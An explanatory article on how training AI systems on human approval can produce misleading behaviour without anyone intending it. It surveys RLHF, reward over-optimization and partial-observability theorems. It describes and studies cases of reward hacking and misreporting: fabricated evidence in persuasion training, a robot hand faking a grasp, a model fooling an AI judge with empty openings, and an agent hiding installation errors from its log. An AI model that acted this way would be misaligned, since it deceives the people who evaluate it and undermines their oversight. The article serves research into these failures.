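# Whether optimizing against human approval yields manipulation without any intent to manipulate

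## What it means to train a system on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers still use it to shape how chatbots answer.

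RLHF rewards what people approve of. This works because approval usually goes with quality, but people can also approve of an answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them. Some researchers argue that strong enough training on approval produces outputs that mislead, flatter or over-stimulate the people who judge them, even if no developer wanted this and the system didn't plan it.

### How the training works

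Developers use human judgment when a goal is easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of training a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula, but the robot moved more elegantly when it learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour to make.

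Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the technical account of that work, also in 2017. In most of their experiments contractors watched two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The average choice took three to five seconds. The researchers then trained a reward model, a neural network that gives any clip a score, r. The scores translate into predicted choices by a formula:

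P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. This fitting doesn't check whether the clip people chose was actually better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but when most people err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as if it were a preference.

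Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions that a model responds to).
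2. The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The prompts in the last step had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors, which makes the method practical because a model can score far more answers than 40 people can read. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader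 sense.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, places it alongside training on example answers and training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Developers also use other AI models as judges in place of people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The worry about approval therefore applies to only part of the training signal, and how much it matters for a given system depends on how heavily the developer weights that part and whether the other signals counteract it.

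### True quality, human approval and the learned score

It is easy to speak of "good" answers without saying good by whose measure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three measures, each of which gives a number to an output:

- True quality, which they write R*, is what the developer actually wants, for example that an answer is correct or that a program works. Experts can usually establish it if they have no time limit and pool their judgments, but this costs too much to do at the scale of training.
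- Human approval, R^human, is the verdict of a real evaluator, typically one person with limited time. Such a person takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors, and tends to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.
- The learned score, R^train, is the number that training uses. It usually comes from a reward model, which predicts approval and so picks up the evaluators' weaknesses along with their good judgment.

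The learned score can diverge from human approval, and human approval can diverge from true quality. In the first case, an output scores well although any person would reject it. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Such failures waste effort but seldom mislead anyone, because a reader sees at once that something is wrong. The second case is the one that bears on manipulation, because people approve of an output that is worse than they think.

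Wen and colleagues point out that fooling people this way is harder for a system than fooling a reward model, because the system receives only the reward model's score during training, so the people and the reward model must share the same flaw. For example, if evaluators can be swayed by a well-made argument for a wrong answer, a reward model that learns from them may be too, and a system that learns to produce such arguments to raise its score will then also mislead people. They then tested this hypothesis with human evaluators.

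Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Lambert quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The amount of pressure matters, and developers can limit it. In RLHF the usual way is to subtract a penalty from the learned score:

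reward = learned score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the system's probabilities for its outputs have moved since RLHF began, and λ (lambda) is a number the developer sets. The smaller λ is, the further the system can move from its earlier behaviour to get a higher score. The developer therefore partly controls optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high-scoring outputs over low-scoring ones. Lambert thinks penalties can reduce the underlying problem but RLHF can never fully solve it, because its target is itself a learned approximation.

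### Paid annotators and users

The evaluators in the InstructGPT work were annotators, people a developer pays to judge outputs. Developers can also learn from the system's users. A user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and Lambert notes that ordinary behaviour is also informative, since asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message all suggest that the user was disappointed with the last response.

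*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why companies find user feedback attractive. It is free and keeps arriving, so training can continue without new rounds of paid labelling. Satisfied users also use a product more, which benefits the company commercially. And user feedback lets a system adapt to each person's needs, which the average opinion of a few dozen contractors does not. The data also takes a different form, because a thumbs-up rates a single response instead of comparing two. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, that is, inclined to flatter and agree.

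Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers about their own plans, beliefs or troubles. Users have a personal stake in hearing that they are right, so flattery should raise their ratings more than annotators' ratings. Annotators, however, may not know what the person who asked the question needed, and a developer who relies on them has to assume that their ratings in a controlled setting match what users want. Williams and colleagues think all feedback is somewhat imperfect and open to gaming. But the results of an experiment with one group may not hold for the other.

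### Where intent could lie

The claim that manipulation happens "without intent" is incomplete until we specify whose intent is missing. Intent here means choosing an act because of the effect one expects it to have, and it could be missing from the developer, the trained model or the training process.

The developer's intent is the easiest to describe. When Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "unintended", they mean that the developers did not intend it, and they check this by asking whether the reward, the training data or the prompts encouraged deception. An experiment in which researchers instruct a model to deceive people fails this check. Developers may still be to blame for behaviour they did not intend. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) insist that designers are responsible for the safety of their systems, even when those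 systems behave in ways they did not foresee.

The trained model might have an intent that its developer lacks. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's moral status. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to test for intent, partly because they cannot directly observe what a language model expects or aims at.

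The training process has no intent. It computes scores and changes numbers, but this creates incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. A system can have an incentive without ever acting on it, for instance because it had too little training or settled early on another behaviour that scored well enough. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating text from the internet, without being rewarded for it.

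In an early case from 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with a person judging its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluator could not tell this from a real grasp, and it was presumably easier to achieve. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of cases in which systems meet an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose, lists the hand as an example of errors introduced through human feedback.

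The developers plainly did not want a hand that only looked as if it were grasping. Nothing in the published accounts requires us to assume that the hand's controller represented a camera, a person or a false belief. Some of its movements happened to look like grasping on the screen, the evaluator preferred the clips that showed them, and training made those movements more common. OpenAI dealt with the problem without having to find or remove a wish to deceive. It drew thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

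### The argument in four premises

The general claim extends what happened with the robot hand to systems that talk to people. It rests on four premises:

1. Approval and true quality come apart. For some tasks there are outputs that evaluators approve of although they are worse than others the evaluators would reject.
2. Some of the outputs that exploit this gap are within the system's reach, so that it produces them at least occasionally during training.
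3. Training favours these outputs. They score higher than the honest alternatives that the system can also produce, and the developer's penalties and other reward signals do not cancel the advantage.
4. The result deserves the name manipulation, even if neither the developer nor the system chose the outputs for their effect on the evaluator.

The argument depends most on its premise about what training favours, which does not follow from the two before it. Even when evaluators are easy to fool, a correct answer may still score better than any trick, and more training on approval then makes the system more accurate. Whether honest or misleading outputs score higher depends on the task, the evaluator and the system's abilities, so the argument alone is not enough to predict how often manipulation will result.

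Unlike the other premises, the last one cannot be established by an experiment on scores and error rates. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires a manipulator who means to do it. The robot hand satisfies all the other premises, yet one could reasonably say that the evaluator misread a picture and nobody was manipulated. A chatbot that has learned to reassure anxious people because reassurance earns a thumbs-up is a harder case, since it influences people's feelings about their own lives, while the robot hand only exploited a camera angle.

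## Why selecting for approval can select for misleading answers

Training on approval favours high-scoring outputs, whether they are good or the evaluator misjudged them. The source of the evaluator's errors largely determines whether stronger selection produces better answers or more misleading ones.

### Selecting with random errors

Suppose that approval is the sum of two numbers:

approval = quality + error

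Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer who cannot observe quality directly generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval, a method called best-of-n sampling.

With ten outputs, the winner's approval is about 2.18 on average, and quality and error each contribute about 1.09. With 1,000 outputs it is about 4.58, or 2.29 from each. The split is even because quality and error vary equally. In general, quality contributes this share of the winner's approval:

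variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the share would fall to one fifth. The highest-rated of 1,000 outputs would have a quality of about 1.45 and an error of about 5.80.

Evaluators therefore overrate the winner, and stronger selection makes them overrate it more. But the winner is still much better than an average output, and the winner among 1,000 outputs is better than the winner among ten. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved that when errors are normal and independent, expected quality always rises with approval. An evaluator who knows how large the errors tend to be can also correct for them, in this case by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this overrating "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, and describes it as the easiest form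 of the problem to overcome.

This arithmetic alone doesn't produce manipulation, because the errors are random and the outputs that benefit from them share nothing a system could learn to repeat. For a system to learn to give misleading answers, the errors must correlate with some feature of the output that it can reproduce.

### Selecting with a rare trick

Now suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds ten points to approval and nothing to quality, while everything else stays the same.

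| Number of outputs to choose from | Winner's average quality, random errors only | Winner's average quality, with the rare trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

The trick hardly ever appears among ten outputs. It appears at least once among 1,000 outputs about 63% of the time, and then an output containing it is nearly always chosen, however poor the rest of that output is. Choosing from 1,000 outputs therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 100.

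El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the general effect of selecting on a measure depends on how often very large errors in the measure occur. If large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies, the measure only gradually loses its value as people select on it. If very large errors are much more common than equally large differences in quality, selecting for still higher scores beyond some point makes the outcome worse, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality.

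### An invented example: made-up evidence

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A model answers factual questions and can find the right answer half the time. Its evaluators accept 80% of right answers. They accept 40% of wrong answers stated plainly, but 70% of wrong answers that come with made-up evidence, such as a study that doesn't exist.

| What the model does | Right answers | Approval | Accepted answers that are right |
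|---|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Adds made-up evidence when wrong | 50% | 75% | 53% |
| Learns all the right answers | 100% | 80% | 100% |

If training cannot make the model more accurate, it can still raise approval from 60% to 75% by making fabrication more common. The model answers as many questions correctly as before, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, rises from 40% to 70%. A developer who looked only at approval would see a large improvement, but approval has become weaker evidence that an answer is right. Two out of three accepted answers were right before training, and slightly more than half are right afterwards.

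If the model can learn the right answers, its approval reaches 80%, which is more than it gets by fabricating. But it has to learn nearly all of them, because a model that never fabricates must be right on 87.5% of questions to match the 75% approval that fabrication gets immediately. Fabrication also weakens the incentive to learn. Without it, turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. Once the model fabricates, the same improvement adds only 10. A model that is halfway to knowing the subject gets the most approval by answering correctly where it can and fabricating everywhere else.

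### When truth wins and when persuasion wins

The outcome depends partly on the gap between how often evaluators accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones that look well supported. If they accepted 85% of answers with fabricated evidence, those answers would be approved more often than right ones, and even a model that knew the truth would receive more reward for a wrong answer. The gap shrinks when evaluators see only part of what the system did, and grows when they have better tools or a second system that argues the opposite case.

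Evidence on how people react to citations suggests that the gap varies a great deal. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on a public platform where users compare answers from AI systems that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the study's scale, and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, by 0.27. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. None of these studies measured how often people accept false answers, but they suggest that the 70% in the invented example could be realistic for casual users and too high for careful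 readers.

How much effort it takes to be right, compared with looking right, also matters. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a model from the economics of employment contracts in which a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the aspects left out never receive more effort than they would under the developer's ideal division, and usually receive less. If evaluators struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward puts too much weight on pleasing people, and the model predicts flattery. However, the result compares the system with an ideal, not with the system before training, so a system with more capacity could still improve on every aspect. The result also follows rather directly from the assumption that effort tracks the reward,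 and it gives no estimate of how large the distortion is in practice.

People face the same choice when others grade them. Teachers evaluated on their pupils' test scores can teach the subject or drill the test. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) warns against treating every effort to raise a score as gaming, since some of it is real improvement. In the mathematical model of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), where people climb through levels by passing successive thresholds, gaming that takes extremely little effort can remove all incentive to improve. A language model can invent a study in one sentence, while finding the right answer may take knowledge it doesn't have.

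Weak selection leaves rare tricks rare, as the table with the ten-point trick illustrates, but very strong selection finds them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of highly capable systems that pursue imperfectly specified outcomes. In that model, limiting a system's capability by the right amount avoids the worst results and still produces valuable ones.

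An experiment with real models closely resembles the invented example. Wei, Desai and colleagues (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An AI model played the juror and stated how likely it was to convict after each of three rounds. The reward was almost entirely the change in that number. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any further "evidence" as fabricated. The fixed list also meant that the prosecutor couldn't strengthen its case by finding new facts, much as the invented model cannot become more accurate.

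After 100 training steps against a juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt, the smallest model raised that belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 arguments and found that fabrication, misrepresentation and pressuring the juror were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, but honest strategies such as logical argument also did well. Since the reward didn't distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, training could favour whichever were easiest to find. The comparison is limited because the juror was an AI model, and the same model labelled the fabrications. The researchers also trained for persuasion on purpose, although they did not ask for false claims.

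### Why the search resembles an adversary

A person who wanted to fool an evaluator might try many messages, note which ones the evaluator wrongly accepted, and send more like them. Training on a fixed evaluator follows the same steps, but no part of it needs to represent the evaluator as an opponent. Similarly, harmless hoverflies evolved to look like wasps because birds ate fewer of the flies that did, without the flies needing to know anything about birds.

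A reward model that stays fixed throughout training makes the same mistake every time, whereas a person who noticed the deception would become more careful. Once an output exploits a weakness in the reward model, training can spread the same behavior to thousands of other prompts.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example found by accident. The researchers were training a model to solve problems while a second language model compared each answer with a reference solution and accepted or rejected it. The trained model learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge kept accepting these answers. In later tests, some strong open models accepted the phrase "Thought process:" alone 60% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a single colon in up to 35% of cases on one set of problems.

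Nobody had designed an attack on the judge, and the trained model hardly needed to understand it, since a few empty words were enough. A human reader would have rejected such answers immediately, so the learned score did not match human approval. When Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, it accepted almost none of the phrases they tested. This repair was possible because people could recognise the fault, and it is harder when the people who label the examples make the same mistake as the judge.

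Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates the measure used to score it. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might stop applying once systems became capable of it.

### Does training really search?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning does not examine every possible output and settle on the one with the highest score, as the word "search" can suggest. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output, so it cannot strengthen a behaviour that the system never tries. The theorems that guarantee the highest-scoring behaviour assume that the learner tries every option often enough, which no practical system does. These researchers also argue that a system selected for high reward does not necessarily want reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving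 descendants, but most people want other things.

The objection is right about systems that supposedly study their evaluator and plan to maximise the score, but the argument about approval requires only that misleading outputs sometimes occur and score better than the alternatives. InstructGPT's last training step used about 31,000 prompts. With one answer per prompt, a trick that appears in one of every 1,000 answers would occur about 31 times, so training would have examples to reinforce. A trick that appears once in ten million answers would probably never occur.

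Language models start with many such tricks because the human writing they learn from contains flattery, bluffing and invented sources. The prosecutor models already made up about one claim per trial before reinforcement learning. Researchers who raise the objection often accept that trained models find unintended ways to score well, and deny only that the models pursue the score for its own sake. Wang and Huang also require only that a system behave as if it were maximising something, which is how economists describe consumers.

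The objection does make the prediction less certain, because what training reinforces depends on what the system happens to try early on. A model that soon learns to answer correctly produces fewer wrong answers, so training has fewer chances to reward fabrication. Training may therefore not reach the behaviour that would, in theory, score highest.

### Do penalties prevent it?

The penalty for moving away from the starting model gives a reason for optimism, because a system that must stay close to its starting point cannot turn a rare trick into a universal habit. The effect has an exact form. If training runs to completion, the probability of each output becomes

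new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Applied to the invented example, a fabricated answer scores 0.7 and a plain wrong one 0.4. Suppose the model initially fabricates in 5% of its wrong answers. With a strong penalty (λ = 0.3), it ends up fabricating in about 12% of them. With λ = 0.1 the figure is 51%, and with λ = 0.05 it is 96%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same formula in a small example with three possible answers. The worst one has a starting probability of only 2% but the highest reward, so a weak enough penalty makes it the usual answer.

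The penalty slows all changes alike, whether the model is learning a fact or a trick, so a developer who strengthens it gives up some real improvement too. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like ending training early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty, although they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

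Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that penalising a system's distance from its starting point is enough if errors are independent of quality and very large errors are sufficiently rare. Quality can then keep rising as the developer relaxes the penalty. If extreme errors are common enough, a system can get an enormous average score by very occasionally producing an extreme output. This hardly moves it from its starting point, and its answers need be no better than before. The two reward models they tested appeared to have no such extremes, which is reassuring. However, the proof that the penalty is enough also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. It fails in the fabrication example, where evaluators overrate wrong answers the most.

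Small changes to a model can also do harm when they go in the wrong direction. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model for legal questions that was trained on an automatic score. The model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its logged distance from the starting model stayed below 0.01. On a larger test of 320 questions at the end of training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

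### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization means optimizing for a score past the point where real quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against these using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. This let them track both the score being optimized and the gold score it was supposed to improve.

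The gold score first rose and then fell, while the training score continued upwards. With d as the square root of the distance from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), and any further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A larger language model did not over-optimize more, though they tested only two sizes.

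The fall matters because independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce it. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer improves them.

Later work found the same pattern under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score must lower quality, and a method for choosing how hard to select. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured quality by whether answers to school mathematics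 problems were correct. Accuracy under best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as the number of outputs grew, but it kept rising when the selection penalized answers that were unusual for the reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback to the picture. They treat answers as draws from a normal distribution and prove that the gain in quality can be at most

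σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the permitted distance from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because only the smaller quantity in the minimum counts, moving further from the starting model than the comparisons justify brings no guaranteed gain, and it risks over-optimization. More comparisons help, but very slowly, because quality grows with the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per prompt, and the predicted curve closely matched the best quality achieved.

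Their results support the milder view that careful selection mostly finds better answers. But as in the 2022 work, another model supplied the "true" verdicts, which Gao and colleagues named as their main limitation. Their experiments capture the difference between a reward model and its judge, but not the judge's own mistakes. They cited the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example of what their method could not detect.

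## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Even a careful evaluator can approve bad work when much of it happens out of sight. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up sees the answer but usually not the web pages behind it, and someone who asks an AI agent to set up a computer may read only a short log afterwards. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when a competent evaluator with stable preferences sees only part of what happened.

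### What happened and what the evaluator believes

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a run of the task is a sequence of states, written s. The evaluator sees only observations, O(s), and different runs can produce the same ones. The model uses these quantities:

- The true return, G(s), is the total reward the evaluator would give the run after seeing all of it.
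- The belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability the evaluator assigns to run s′ after seeing observations o.
- The believed return, G_obs(s), is the average return of the runs the evaluator considers possible, weighted by those probabilities.
- J and J_obs are the averages of the true and the believed return over all the runs that a policy produces. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the system's actions in each state.

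In symbols, the believed return is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

The evaluator compares two runs and usually picks the one they believe has the higher return, following the same kind of formula that reward models use. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G and treats the policy with the highest J_obs as the best.

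### An agent that hides error messages

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers always works and earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can install CUDA in the normal way, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator would deduct another point for a hidden failure. The agent can also stop after the drivers, which leaves no trace of CUDA either.

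Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it.

| What happens after the drivers | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
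| Agent doesn't try | None | 1 | −2 |

An agent that installs CUDA with normal logging gets an average reward of 3.5, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. An agent that hides errors gets only 3.0, but the evaluator believes it gets 4.5. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, although an evaluator who saw everything would prefer the normal log. Hiding errors replaces a visible failure, which the evaluator values at −4, with no error message, which the evaluator values at −2, without making any more installations succeed.

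If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, the agent does better by hiding it whenever the evaluator's suspicion on seeing a silent log is below 5 / (5 + r), which here is about 83%. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with various penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding to normal logging where the formula predicted. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses the more general term "observation interference" for actions that give a person a less informative signal than another available action would.

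### Two kinds of failure

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a run:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over a policy's runs gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), where π stands for the policy. The agent that hides errors has an overestimation error of 3 whenever the installation fails, which happens half the time, so its average is 1.5. Two failures follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy, here the truly best one, π*:

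- Deceptive inflation means making things look better than they are. The policy has a higher overestimation error than π* and also a higher believed return: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*).
- Overjustification means paying a real cost to make good work visible. The policy has a lower underestimation error than π* but also a lower true return: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*).

Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, so it isn't deception. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

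A second installation task can produce either kind of failure. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may now add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation earns 5 points, a failed one loses 1, and the chance of success is again one half. The normal log reports only errors, so a log with no errors could mean that NumPy works or that the agent skipped it. A detailed log would prove success, but it loses a point because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. The best policy is to install NumPy with the normal log, which earns 2 points on average.

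If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, RLHF selects the detailed log, which is worth 1.5 points. If the evaluator thinks the chance is 90%, RLHF selects a policy that skips NumPy. The agent earns nothing, but the evaluator credits it with 4.5 points.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Consider a policy that maximizes believed return but isn't truly best, and a truly best policy that doesn't maximize believed return. Lang and colleagues proved that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The proof takes four steps:

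1. For any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).
2. Averaging over a policy's runs gives E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).
3. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. The right-hand side is therefore larger for the trained policy, and so is the left-hand side.
4. The left-hand side can grow only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

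The theorem gives no estimate of how often or how badly RLHF goes wrong. Sometimes the policy with the highest believed return also has the highest true return, and then nothing goes wrong. But the proof's steps apply to any two policies where one has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the other, so training that stops before reaching the optimum can fail in the same ways.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's extra error in its favour is at least as large as the true return it gives up. In the CUDA example, hiding errors gives up 0.5 of true return and gains 1.5 from the evaluator's error. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small language models to answer questions, rewarding only the final result, and the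 models came to use a forbidden source of answers almost every time.

The proof doesn't refer to the agent's beliefs or goals. A policy is only a rule for choosing actions, and the only beliefs in the model are the evaluator's. If an agent learns to discard error messages by imitating scripts on the internet, and training then reinforces the habit, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation just as an agent that planned to deceive would. Lang and colleagues justify the word "deceptive" by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. In their model, a higher J_obs stands in for that pursuit. In another of their examples, a run begins in a bad state by chance, and the policy passes up a reward, which hides from the evaluator how the run began.

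### Does a suspicious evaluator remove the effect?

In this model, the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes, but a person who expects concealment can treat silence as a bad sign. In the CUDA example, if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, hiding errors has a believed return of 3.3, less than the 3.5 for normal logging, so RLHF selects the honest policy.

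The same suspicion does harm when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But the log would look the same if the agent had tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. The suspicious evaluator thinks this is probably what happened and values the log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, so RLHF selects that policy, and the evaluator's suspicion leads to overjustification instead of deceptive inflation.

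An ideal evaluator could avoid both failures. Lang and colleagues proved that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and draws perfect inferences from it. If an agent always hides errors, this evaluator would know that a silent log means a failure and would value it at −5. The paper calls this case unrealistic because a person who knew the policy that well could work out the policy's value without watching the agent. Even if evaluators grow suspicious during training, a fixed reward model won't reflect their suspicion until the developer collects new comparisons.

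Experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Almost every sender would have done better by disclosing if receivers had assumed the worst about silence, but many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. Evaluators of AI systems may seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a log left out.

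In some cases the evaluator can't fix the problem by being more suspicious. Suppose an agent can do a job properly, do it badly, or fail openly. Bad work looks the same to the evaluator as successful proper work, but proper work occasionally ends in open failure. If the evaluator prefers the clean result, bad work earns more approval than proper work because it always looks clean. If the evaluator prefers open failure, the agent learns to fail. Proper work is not the most rewarded option under either preference, even if the evaluator doesn't follow the formula for choices.

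*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a person comparing answers from two systems, one better informed than the other. If each system's reward depends only on how strongly the person believes it is the better informed one, the less informed system gains by giving moderate answers that the person already finds plausible. The person can counteract this by strategically choosing which system to reward.

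The assumptions favour the evaluator in one respect, because the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world and the agent cannot describe its own work. A chatbot can describe its work, as when the booking assistant trained on user ratings falsely reports a success.

### Modelling what the evaluator can see

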